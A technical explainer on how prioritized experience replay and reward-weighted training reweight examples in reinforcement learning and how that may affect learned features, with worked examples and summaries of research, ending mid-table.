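# How prioritized replay and reward-weighted training affect the features a learning system forms

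## Stored experience, training weights and learned features

Prioritized experience replay and reward-weighted training are machine-learning methods that give some training examples more weight than others. Prioritized replay repeats the experiences that a learning system predicted badly. Reward-weighted training repeats, or keeps only, the behaviour that earned reward. Both belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and developers now train language models with methods related to reward-weighted training. Researchers adopted both methods to make systems learn faster or score higher. Whether the methods also change what a neural network represents internally is a separate question.

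### Agents, values and errors

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a warehouse. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a next state. The stored record of a step's state, action, reward and next state is called a transition. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, so most agents learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a state, or from a given action in that state. Later rewards count for less in this total because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The discounted total that actually follows a step is its return.

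An agent could wait until the end of a game and then correct its estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects them after every transition. It compares the value the agent had predicted with the reward it received plus the discounted value it now predicts for the next state. The gap is the TD error:

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(state)

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example with three squares in a row. Stepping off the far end gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the agent steps off the end, it predicts 0 and receives 1, so the error is 1 and the estimate for that step rises to 1. In the second episode, the step from the second square to the third gives no reward but leads to a square now valued at 1. The target for that step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and since the old estimate was 0, the error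 is 0.9. In the third episode, the correction reaches the first square, with a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By then, the error is 0 for the last step, which is the only one that gives a reward.

The simplest agents use each transition once and then discard it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul et al., 2015) identifies two problems with this. Consecutive transitions resemble each other, which disrupts gradient-based training, and the agent soon forgets rare experiences that it could have used later. A replay buffer addresses both problems by storing transitions, usually in a fixed-size, first-in, first-out queue, and training on random batches drawn from it. In the Atari agents that Schaul et al. built on, the buffer held the last million transitions, and the agent trained on a batch of 32 for every 4 new ones, so each transition was sampled eight times on average. The actual number varies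 by chance. When Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, simulated uniform sampling from a buffer of 20 transitions, some were occasionally sampled more than ten times in a run and others not at all.

### One form for every method

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on an example. For a value network the loss is typically the squared TD error. For a network that imitates recorded behaviour it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded action, or, in a language model, to the recorded answer. Either way, one can write the total as

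L = Σ w_i·loss_i

where w_i is the training weight of example i, its share of the total training signal. Plain uniform replay sets every w_i to 1/N for a buffer of N transitions.

Training can give an example more weight by drawing it more often or by multiplying its loss. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that the two methods are interchangeable on average. For example, if four transitions have priorities 4, 2, 1 and 1, sampling in proportion to priority draws them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Uniform sampling with loss multipliers of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2 gives the same expected gradient, which determines how training changes the network's parameters. An importance-sampling correction counteracts prioritized sampling by shrinking the updates from oversampled transitions, and at full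 strength it returns all four expected weights to 1/4. The transitions are still drawn at different frequencies, so the noise in training differs from that of uniform sampling even when the average update is the same.

Even when all examples have equal weight, badly predicted ones influence training more, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that uniform sampling with squared error moves the network in the same expected direction as sampling in proportion to error with an absolute-error loss, whose gradient has the same size for every example. Prioritizing by error therefore strengthens the emphasis that ordinary training already places on badly predicted examples.

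The methods differ in what determines the weights. Prioritized replay uses prediction error. Reward-weighted regression uses the reward or return that an action led to, and filtered behaviour cloning applies a threshold to it, so that a trajectory counts fully or not at all. Classifier training often sets weights by class or group. For example, if 95 photographs show dogs on grass and 5 show dogs on snow, giving each group half the total weight makes one snow photograph count 19 times as much as one grass photograph. Some methods combine these approaches. Schaul and colleagues describe an earlier method that split the replay buffer into positive and negative rewards and drew a fixed fraction from each.

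### A large error is not a high reward

Murphy's row of squares shows how much these rules can differ. The table shows how each rule divides the training weight among the agent's three steps, assuming that the agent walks straight to the exit from the start of the third episode.

| Step | Reward | Return | TD error | Share by error | Share by reward | Share by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
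| First square to second | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Second square to third | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Third square to exit | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 37% |

Weighting by error puts all the weight on a step with no reward, though practical versions of prioritized replay add a small constant so that no transition drops out entirely. Weighting by immediate reward puts all the weight on a step the agent already predicts perfectly. Weighting by return spreads the weight almost evenly, because all three steps belong to a successful walk.

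An agent can also badly misjudge a worthless state. If it values a side passage at 0.8 but finds a dead end with no reward, the error is −0.8. Prioritized replay ignores the sign of the error, so this transition becomes one of the most rehearsed in the buffer, while a reward-weighted method gives it no weight. Random rewards also produce errors. If a machine gives a reward of 1 on half of its plays and 0 on the rest, its true value is 0.5, and an agent that has learned this value is still off by 0.5 on every play. Schaul and colleagues therefore warn that the TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

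The error used in prioritized replay depends on both the transition and the agent, and it usually shrinks as the agent learns. A recorded reward doesn't change, so with reward weighting, a routine success keeps its weight long after the agent has mastered it.

### Representation and readout

A deep network computes its output in stages. The hidden layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the activations, and these make up the representation. The last layer, the readout, turns the representation into values, actions or labels. For a value network with a linear last layer,

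Q(s, a) = u_a · φ(s)

where φ(s) is the representation of state s and u_a is the list of readout weights for action a. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations: "there is a wall on the left", say. Usage varies. Many deep reinforcement learning papers, *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) among them, use "features" for the activations of the last hidden layer as a whole.

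Training weights scale the updates to both the readout and the hidden layers. When example i has weight w_i and error δ_i, the readout's update is proportional to w_i·δ_i·φ(s_i), and the hidden layers receive an error signal proportional to w_i·δ_i·u_a, passed back through the network.

Where one divides the representation from the value function matters in practice. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal in a small maze, froze the representation, and trained new value layers on top of it for other goals. They counted the representation as transferring if the new agent learned faster than one starting from scratch. It never transferred with a linear value function but could with a non-linear one, though a standard network trained only on the first goal still did worse than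 starting from scratch. A representation can evidently contain useful information in a form that a single linear layer cannot use.

### Three things the weights could change

Training weights could change which features a system forms. Similarly, a forager who learns about mushrooms in a wood where every species is edible has no reason to look at the gills, and may never learn to tell them apart.

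Prioritized replay and reward-weighted training could change how fast a feature forms without changing which features the system eventually learns. Similarly, a student who drills the flashcards she got wrong may learn to tell two similar words apart in a week instead of a month, but finish the year with the same vocabulary as everyone else.

Prioritized replay and reward-weighted training could instead change how strongly the readout uses a feature the system would have anyway. Similarly, a driver who has just paid a speeding fine gives more attention to roadside signs, though he could already read them.

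These effects are easy to confuse in a trained network. A single snapshot cannot show whether a missing feature will form later or never, so a claim about speed needs checkpoints from several points in training. A change in behaviour may come from a new feature or from a new use of an old one, and the behaviour alone does not show which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, makes the same distinction in defining model diffing, the comparison of two models' insides. The models may differ because only one of them has certain features, or because they use shared features differently.

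### Tools for looking inside, and their limits

The most common tool is the linear probe, which goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher freezes the network, records its activations on many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property of the inputs from those activations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes its use on Atari agents, where researchers train the probe to predict the true state of the game. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it, and it may be left over from earlier processing.

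*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the system has already learned. One remedy is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 90% on the real property and 85% on the random labels, only the five-point difference is meaningful evidence that the system represents the property. A low score is weak evidence that the property is absent, because the system may represent it in non-linear form.

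Testing whether a network uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the network was probably relying on that information, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If the output stays the same, the network may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

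Similarity measures compare two networks' activations on the same inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for instance, measures how far inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, ignoring rotations of the activation space. The resulting single score can show that prioritized and uniform training led to different representations, but not which feature differs. Barez and colleagues note that recent studies found some conclusions drawn from such scores to be fragile.

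Effective rank estimates how many independent dimensions a representation uses. Researchers stack the activations for many inputs into a matrix, compute its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions), and count how many of the largest are needed to reach a set share of the total. With singular values of 12, 5, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 90%, the effective rank is three. Some papers, including *No Representation, No Trust*, square the values first, which gives two in this example, so ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

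A very low rank is a bad sign. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), agents whose representations had collapsed made no progress. Above that level, rank is only loosely related to performance. Rank also changes during training. In the Atari experiments of *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), it fell early, rose again, and at some learning rates collapsed. Because rank is only a count, a network could swap one feature for another and keep the same rank.

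Dormant neurons are units that have almost stopped responding. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a neuron's average activation by the average for its layer and call the neuron dormant if the ratio is at or below a threshold. They use thresholds of 0.1 and 0.025, so a neuron with a ratio of 0.05 is dormant under the first but not the second. They found that dormant neurons accumulate as value-learning agents train, and that pruning them did not change the agents' scores. But a network with many dormant neurons learned a new target less well than a freshly initialized one. The number of dormant neurons is therefore better evidence about a network's capacity to form new features than about the features it already has.

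Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to name the property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Researchers then work out what each direction responds to. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features; frequent, clear features tend to recur and rare ones vary. This makes the effects of training weights harder to study, because the examples a method boosts are often rare. Separate autoencoders for a uniformly trained and a reweighted network would learn many different features even if the networks were identical.

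Crosscoders reduce that problem by fitting one set of features to several models at once, with a separate decoder to rebuild each model's activations. A feature that contributes to only one model's reconstruction may reflect a real difference between the models. But a shared feature can also look exclusive to one model, either because of a common form of the training penalty or because the feature's direction rotated during fine-tuning. Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model to counter the tendency of standard crosscoders to favour shared features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), some features that the crosscoder had classed as shared pointed in almost exactly opposite directions in the two models.

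## Prioritized experience replay: sampling by prediction error

Schaul and colleagues added prioritized replay to DQN (deep Q-network), a value-learning agent that plays Atari games from the screen image. DQN had previously sampled its replay buffer uniformly. In the prioritized version, the exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours experiences with large prediction errors, and the exponent β sets how fully importance-sampling weights correct for that preference.

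### The algorithm step by step

The simplest rule would be to replay whichever transition has the largest error. Schaul and colleagues tried this greedy rule and found that it keeps the agent on a small part of its experience. A network's errors shrink slowly, so the same few transitions return again and again and the agent can overfit to them. A transition with a random reward may stay near the top for good. They made the choice random instead, with better odds for larger errors. In their Atari agents, the procedure runs as follows:

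1. The agent acts and stores the new transition. It has no error for this transition yet, so it assigns the highest priority seen so far.
2. At regular intervals, the agent draws a batch from the buffer. Transition i has probability P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, where p_i is its priority.
3. For each transition in the batch, the agent computes a correction factor w_i = (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. It divides every factor by the largest one, so the correction can shrink an update but never enlarge it.
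4. The agent recalculates the TD error δ_i with its current network and stores |δ_i| + ε as the new priority, where ε is a small constant.
5. The agent multiplies the gradient of each prediction by w_i·δ_i, adds up the results, and changes the network accordingly.

With α = 0, every transition has the same chance. With α = 1, the chance is proportional to the priority.

Step 4 describes the proportional variant. In the rank-based variant, the agent sorts the buffer by error and gives the transition in position k a priority of 1/k, so the largest error gets a priority of 1 however large it is.

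The agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so most priorities in a large buffer are out of date. In Murphy's row of squares, the error of the middle step jumps from 0 to 0.9 once the agent knows the value of the exit, but that step's stored priority is still close to 0. Schaul and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The agent can raise the priority of the preceding transition whenever a replay produces a large error, or it can add a bonus that grows with the time since a transition's last replay.

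Oversampling also biases the values the agent learns. A lucky outcome usually has a larger error than an ordinary one, so the agent replays it too often and its value estimate drifts upwards. The correction cancels this effect at β = 1. Schaul and colleagues start with a lower β and raise it linearly to 1 by the end of training. They reason that a small bias hardly matters early on, when the targets are changing so much, and that unbiased updates matter most near convergence.

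### Four transitions

Schaul and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4 for the proportional variant after a search on eight Atari games. Suppose a buffer holds four transitions with TD errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the errors to the power 0.6 (and ignoring ε) gives 0.875, 0.577, 0.381 and 0.251, which sum to 2.084. The first transition is therefore sampled with probability 0.875/2.084 = 0.42, and its correction factor is (1/(4 × 0.42))^0.4 = 0.81. The last transition has the largest factor, 1.34. Dividing every factor by 1.34 gives 0.61 for the first transition and 1 for the last.

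| TD error | Sampling probability | Correction factor | Share of training weight | Share of expected gradient | Share of gradient under uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 0.61 | 35% | 62% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 0.72 | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.85 | 21% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.00 | 17% | 4% | 7% |

The training weight is the sampling probability times the correction factor, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. A transition with eight times the error gets only about twice the weight. The gradient columns also include the effect of squared error, which gives transitions with larger errors larger gradients even under uniform replay. The worst-predicted transition accounts for 53% of the gradient under uniform replay and 62% with prioritization, a fairly mild change.

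The variants differ most when one error is extreme. If the first error were 80 instead of 0.8, proportional sampling would draw that transition 92% of the time. Rank-based sampling with the same α would still draw it 38% of the time.

### Blind Cliffwalk and Atari

Schaul and colleagues first tested the idea in an artificial environment called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent faces a row of n states with two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode, and the right one leads to the next state. The right action in the last state earns a reward of 1. The right action varies from state to state, so the agent cannot generalize. The researchers filled the buffer by running every possible sequence of actions, which gives 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions. With 16 states, the buffer holds 131,070 transitions, and only one carries a reward.

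Uniform replay rarely draws that transition, and when it does, the agent still has to carry its value back through the preceding states one at a time. The researchers compared uniform replay with an oracle that always picks the transition whose replay most reduces the total error. The gap grew exponentially with the length of the row. Replay by TD error closed much of it, and the methods differed by several orders of magnitude in the number of updates they needed. The greedy version worked only if the initial values were random or optimistic. With initial values of zero, every unrewarded transition seems to have no error and goes to the bottom of the queue.

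The Atari results made the method popular but are now mainly of historical interest. Schaul and colleagues scored each game so that random play counted as 0% and a human player as 100%. Over 49 games, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106%. They also tested Double DQN, a version that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Its median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with proportional priorities, but only to 113% with rank-based ones. The proportional agent needed 38% of the training time to match Double DQN's best median.

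These two comparisons tested different algorithms. The DQN agent used an early rank-based version with no importance-sampling correction, and α fell from 0.5 to 0 during training, so its sampling ended up uniform. The Double DQN agents kept α fixed and raised β to 1. The scores come from one training run per game, and the gains were uneven. With proportional priorities, the Space Invaders score rose from 191% to 693%, while the Alien score fell from 14% to 12%.

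### The equivalent loss

Fujimoto and colleagues worked out which loss would make uniform replay push the network in the same average direction as prioritized replay. Suppose the loss on a transition is |δ|^τ/τ, so that τ = 2 gives the squared error and τ = 1 the absolute error. The gradient of this loss with respect to the prediction has size |δ|^(τ−1). Prioritized sampling multiplies each transition's contribution by its probability, which is proportional to |δ|^α. The correction multiplies it by a factor proportional to P^(−β), and therefore to |δ|^(−αβ). Multiplying the three together gives

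|δ|^(τ−1) · |δ|^α · |δ|^(−αβ) = |δ|^(τ+α−αβ−1)

which is the size of the gradient of a loss with exponent τ + α − αβ. Prioritized replay of a |δ|^τ loss therefore has the same expected gradient, up to a constant, as uniform replay of a loss with that exponent. The proof ignores ε and assumes that every priority is up to date, so for a real buffer the result is an approximation.

With a squared error, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 2 + 0.6 − 0.24 = 2.36. It falls as β rises, to 2.18 at β = 0.7 and to 2 at β = 1.

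An exponent above 2 gives outliers more weight than squared error does. If a machine pays 1 on one play in ten and nothing otherwise, minimizing the squared error gives its true average value, 0.1, while minimizing the absolute error gives the median, 0. With an exponent of 2.36, the estimate q settles where 0.9·q^1.36 = 0.1·(1 − q)^1.36, at about 0.17. The agent overvalues the machine by two thirds because the rare wins produce large errors, which count for too much. DQN limits this problem by switching to an absolute error for errors above 1. With prioritized replay, the exponent for those errors is then 1.36, which puts the estimate somewhere between the median and the mean.

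Because the average update depends only on the exponent, Fujimoto and colleagues could separate the effect of changing the expected gradient from the effect of non-uniform sampling. They built LAP, a corrected form of prioritized replay that samples all transitions with errors below 1 equally often and needs no importance-sampling correction. They also built PAL, a loss for uniform sampling with exactly the same expected gradient as LAP, so any difference between the two must come from the sampling.

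In simulated robot control, they found no meaningful difference between LAP and PAL, so changing the loss was enough to get the full benefit. They added each method to TD3, an actor-critic algorithm in which one network (the critic) learns values and another (the actor) chooses actions. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, TD3 scored about 6,440 alone, 5,630 with ordinary prioritized replay, 7,860 with LAP and 8,270 with PAL.

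The results were different on Atari. Across ten games, LAP improved on Double DQN by a median of 24%, ordinary prioritized replay by 15%, and PAL by only 7%. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that sampling matters more in Atari because some of the games have rare or long-delayed rewards.

### What full correction leaves for features

Full correction (β = 1) gives the same expected gradient as uniform replay, up to a scale factor. This holds even when the priorities are stale, because the correction uses the probabilities with which the agent actually drew the transitions. Any lasting effect of prioritized replay on a network's features must come either from the earlier phase, when β was below 1 and the average update still favoured large errors, or from a change in the noise of the updates. Both can also change how the agent behaves, and so what it later stores in the buffer.

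Under uniform replay, a single draw from the four transitions above produces an update proportional to an error between 0.1 and 0.8. With α = 0.6 and full correction, the agent draws the large errors more often but takes smaller steps on them, so the updates range only from 0.21 to 0.48. The average is 0.375 either way, but the standard deviation falls from 71% of that average to 26%. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the noise is lowest when the agent samples in proportion to gradient size and takes equal steps. Their proof concerns gradients with respect to the network's output. Different inputs also move the network's parameters in different directions, and prioritization does not remove that noise.

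Dividing by the largest correction factor also makes the updates smaller. In the same example, full correction cuts the average update to 48% of its size under uniform replay. Schaul and colleagues note that raising β therefore works much like lowering the learning rate.

They also tested full correction from the first step on a few Atari games, with the same nominal learning rate as uniform replay. It did better than uniform replay on average. Compared with uncorrected prioritization, it learned more slowly at first but was less likely to settle early on a poor policy, and sometimes ended with a higher score. Together with the gap between LAP and PAL, this is good evidence that the sampling can change the outcome even when it does not change the average direction of training. This evidence concerns only scores, because Schaul and colleagues suspected that prioritization also improves representations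 but did not measure them.

### Errors that are a poor guide

Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, give another explanation, besides outlier bias, for the poor results of prioritized replay in robot control. A large TD error means that the critic misjudges at least one of two neighbouring states. The critic can learn from such a transition, but the actor improves by following the critic's valuations, which are unreliable there. Saglam and colleagues therefore train the actor on transitions with small errors and the critic on those with large ones. For part of each batch, they give both networks the same uniformly sampled transitions, because the critic's targets depend on the actor's choices and training the two on entirely separate data is unstable.

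A small TD error doesn't guarantee accurate values either. If the critic overvalues two successive states by 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the mistakes almost cancel and the TD error is only 0.1 in size. Prioritized replay would rarely return to that transition.

An error may also concern a state the agent will never visit again. Yuan and Mattar (2021), in *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation*, multiply the TD error by the transition's "need", the discounted number of times the agent expects to return to the state where the transition starts. The idea comes from neuroscience research on which memories animals replay. In a small maze, an agent that prioritized by error alone took almost 50 episodes to settle on the shortest path, and adding need reduced that number considerably. Adding need also reduced the number of updates in Blind Cliffwalk. For Atari, calculating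 the need of every stored transition took too much computation, so Yuan and Mattar sampled transitions by error and weighted each update by need.

Random outcomes are a more persistent difficulty, since no amount of replay removes their errors. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replace the TD error with an estimate of how much the agent could still learn. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty (E), which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty (A), the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Their priority is

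p = ½·ln(1 + E/A)

This is the information that one observation would provide in a simple Bayesian model with normally distributed noise. Suppose an agent misjudges the average payout of each of two slot machines by 0.5. The steady machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the erratic machine's have a standard deviation of 2. The typical TD error is about 0.5 for the steady machine and 1.6 for the erratic one, so ordinary prioritized replay favours the erratic machine by about three to one. With the squared misjudgement, 0.25, as E, the new priorities are 1.63 for the steady machine and 0.03 for the erratic one. The erratic machine's priority is low because the agent can learn very little about its average from a single payout.

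To estimate both uncertainties, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use an ensemble of predictors, each of which learns a whole distribution of returns. A can be estimated as the spread of the averaged distribution. E combines the ensemble's disagreement with the squared distance to the target. Because the target is a random outcome, E also contains some noise, but dividing by A keeps the priority from growing with that noise.

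They tested the method on five slot machines with equal average payouts and increasing noise. TD-error priorities oversampled the noisy machines. The new priorities did almost as well as an oracle that knew how far each estimate was from the truth. In a maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end, TD-error replay concentrated on the random squares, and the new method learned faster over 300 runs. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, a ten-member ensemble using the new priorities had a higher median score throughout training than an otherwise identical ensemble that used TD errors. The largest gains were in games such as Asterix and Chopper Command, and it did somewhat worse in Breakout and Krull. Using an ensemble added about 12% to the time per iteration on a graphics processor.

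### Replay that favours reward

Other replay methods oversample rewarded transitions, regardless of prediction error. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) introduced the split buffer that Schaul and colleagues describe, using it to train an agent to play text games. Each batch of 64 transitions had 16 with a positive reward and 48 from all the others. In a game set in a four-room house, the agent reached the best possible policy about 50 epochs sooner than with uniform sampling.

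A fixed quota gives more extra weight to success when success is rarer. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reports that 1.3% of 43,069 stored transitions had positive rewards when the agent had 11 possible actions, and 0.1% of 58,608 when it had 21. A quota of one quarter would make each rewarded transition about 25 times as likely to be sampled as an unrewarded one in the first buffer, and about 330 times in the second. The paper uses a gentler rule that samples in proportion to e^reward. A transition with a reward of 1 is then 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as one with a reward of 0, however rare it is.

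A quota of rewarded transitions still leaves out the unrewarded steps that led to the reward. Schaul and colleagues suggested prioritizing whole episodes by their return, partly because rodents appear to replay sequences more often when those sequences ended in reward. Liu, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Prioritized Trajectory Replay* (2023) for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method also replays each trajectory backwards, so the value of a late reward reaches earlier steps quickly.

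In Liu and colleagues' maze tasks, where reward comes only at the goal, most of the benefit came from the backward order. With TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3, the backward order raised the summed score over six mazes from below 100 to 224, and also favouring trajectories with a high average reward raised it to 252. On simulated robots with frequent rewards, the same combination lowered the total from 660 to 640. Favouring trajectories with low uncertainty worked best there, with a total of 699. This is the opposite of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' preference for transitions with more left to learn. An offline agent cannot gather new data to resolve its uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues argue that errors from uncertain trajectories therefore accumulate. Each total averages only three runs, and scores on some mazes varied widely.

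In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and sample each trajectory in proportion to e^(return/T), where a lower temperature T makes the sampling more selective. Suppose 10 trajectories out of 100 succeed with a return of 1 and the others return 0. The successes then make up 45% of the samples at T = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at T = 0.1. Hong and colleagues proved that this sampling amounts to training on data from a different, better-performing policy. This gives many offline algorithms a better starting point, because they stay close to the policy that produced their data.

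The proof that the new policy is better requires a deterministic environment. When luck affects returns, sampling by return also favours lucky trajectories, so a reckless trajectory that happened to succeed gets more weight than otherwise identical ones that failed. Hong and colleagues correct for one source of luck, a favourable starting state, by subtracting the return expected from that state. Across 62 datasets, their sampling clearly helped when reward was sparse and a few good trajectories were mixed with many poor ones, and it did no worse than uniform sampling elsewhere.

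None of these reward-based methods has a counterpart to raising β to 1. They are meant to change the average update, and they do so until training ends. Any influence they have on features is therefore more direct than that of fully corrected prioritized replay.

Developers of language-model agents have adopted similar buffers. *ARPO* (2025) trains agents to operate a computer's graphical interface. It compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing when all of them fail. In that case, *ARPO* replaces one failure with a stored success from the same task. When the buffer is full, it removes the oldest successes to keep the stored behaviour close to the model's own. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes a buffer that holds the 200 highest-reward answers to each prompt and supplies a fixed share of each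 batch from the top tier. It rejects near-copies of stored answers unless they have a higher reward, so that one successful answer and its variants don't fill the buffer.

### Priorities that decay with age

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses on-policy data. The model trains once on answers it has just written, and the developers then discard them. Replaying old answers would save a lot of computation when each attempt involves web searches or other slow steps. But a language model can change so much in a few updates that its old answers no longer resemble what it would write now.

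Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, make priorities fade with age:

p = (|reward| + ε)·e^(−age/τ)

Here τ is a decay constant, unrelated to the loss exponent above, and age is the number of training steps since the model wrote the answer. With the default τ of 500, a priority halves about every 350 steps. After 1,500 steps, an answer with a reward of 1 has a priority of 0.05, which is lower than that of a new answer with a reward of 0.1.

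The exponential form comes from an upper bound on how useful old data can be. To learn from an answer written by an earlier version of the model, one multiplies the answer's update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier one. As the models diverge, a few answers get huge ratios and the rest count for almost nothing. Ma and colleagues show that n old answers are equivalent to at most n·e^(−D) new ones, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probability distributions differ. They then assume, as a convenient approximation, that D grows steadily with the number of training steps, and they tune τ by experiment.

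They tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and reported the best score that each method reached during training:

| Task | On-policy training | Prioritized replay without decay | Prioritized replay with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine (success rate) | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics (success rate) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, easier version (score) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
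| Sokoban, harder version (score) | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, a navigation game, from text (success rate) | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake from images (success rate) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams (success rate) | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Without decay, prioritized replay did worse than no replay on every task. The best decay rate depended on the task. In the easier Sokoban puzzle, the best score was 2.30 with τ = 500 and 1.50 with τ = 1,000. With τ = 1,500, training failed completely. FrozenLake from text did best with τ = 1,000. Replay did not help on two tasks that on-policy training already solved almost perfectly.

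The experiments do not show how much the reward priority contributed. Ma and colleagues did not compare their method with uniform replay of recent answers, and the replay runs made two extra updates for every batch of new attempts. Some of the gain could come from reusing recent data, regardless of how it was prioritized.

Although the method is called prioritized experience replay, in these experiments it set priority by the size of the reward, not by prediction error. When a success earns 1 and a failure 0, failures keep only the tiny priority ε, so the model replays almost only its recent successes.

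## Reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning: training on what was rewarded

Reward-weighted regression is a reinforcement learning method that trains a new policy to imitate the agent's own recorded actions, weighting each action by the return that followed it. The agent then collects fresh data with the new policy and repeats the process. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Dayan and Hinton, who applied expectation-maximization, a general statistical fitting method, to reinforcement learning in 1997. Peters and Schaal developed it into reward-weighted regression in 2007, at first only for tasks in which each action earns its reward immediately.

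### The update and why it works

Take a single decision in which every reward is positive. A policy π that chooses action a with probability π(a) earns J(π) = Σ π(a)·R(a) on average. Expectation-maximization alternates two steps:

1. Compute each action's share of the expected reward under the current policy, q(a) = π(a)·R(a)/J(π).
2. Fit a new policy π′ by maximizing Σ q(a)·log π′(a). This is ordinary imitation of a dataset in which action a appears with frequency q(a).

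The new policy cannot be worse than the old one. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so any new policy satisfies

log J(π′) ≥ log J(π) + Σ q(a)·log(π′(a)/π(a))

The last sum is zero if π′ = π and largest if π′ = q. Moving to q therefore raises the average reward, unless q and π are equal.

For tasks with many steps, Štrupl and colleagues derive the same update in each state:

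π_new(a|s) = π(a|s)·Q(s, a)/V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the old policy's choices. An action whose Q(s, a) is twice V(s) becomes twice as likely.

Suppose two actions earn rewards of 1 and 3, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. The first action contributes 0.5 to the average reward of 2 and the second contributes 1.5, so the new policy chooses them 25% and 75% of the time. In the next round they contribute 0.25 and 2.25, and the split becomes 10% and 90%. Each round triples the odds in favour of the better action.

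### Where zero lies

Adding 10 to both rewards still leaves the better action ahead by 2, but the contributions become 5.5 and 6.5, so the first round gives only 46/54. The odds now grow by a factor of 13/11 per round, and the agent needs about 13 rounds to reach 90% instead of two. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards makes them 0 and 2, and the agent abandons the first action for good after one round. Negative rewards break the method because q would no longer be a set of probabilities. Developers therefore have to shift negative rewards upwards, and Štrupl and colleagues note that the shift can slow learning.

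Exponential weights remove this dependence. Advantage-weighted regression, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019 for deep networks and stored data, gives an action the weight e^(β·A). The advantage A = Q − V measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and β sets how selective the weights are. Adding 10 to both rewards also adds 10 to the average, so the advantages remain −1 and +1. The exponential weights do depend on the scale of the rewards, which proportional weights ignore:

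| Policy after one round from 50/50 | Rewards 1 and 3 | Rewards 11 and 13 | Rewards 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
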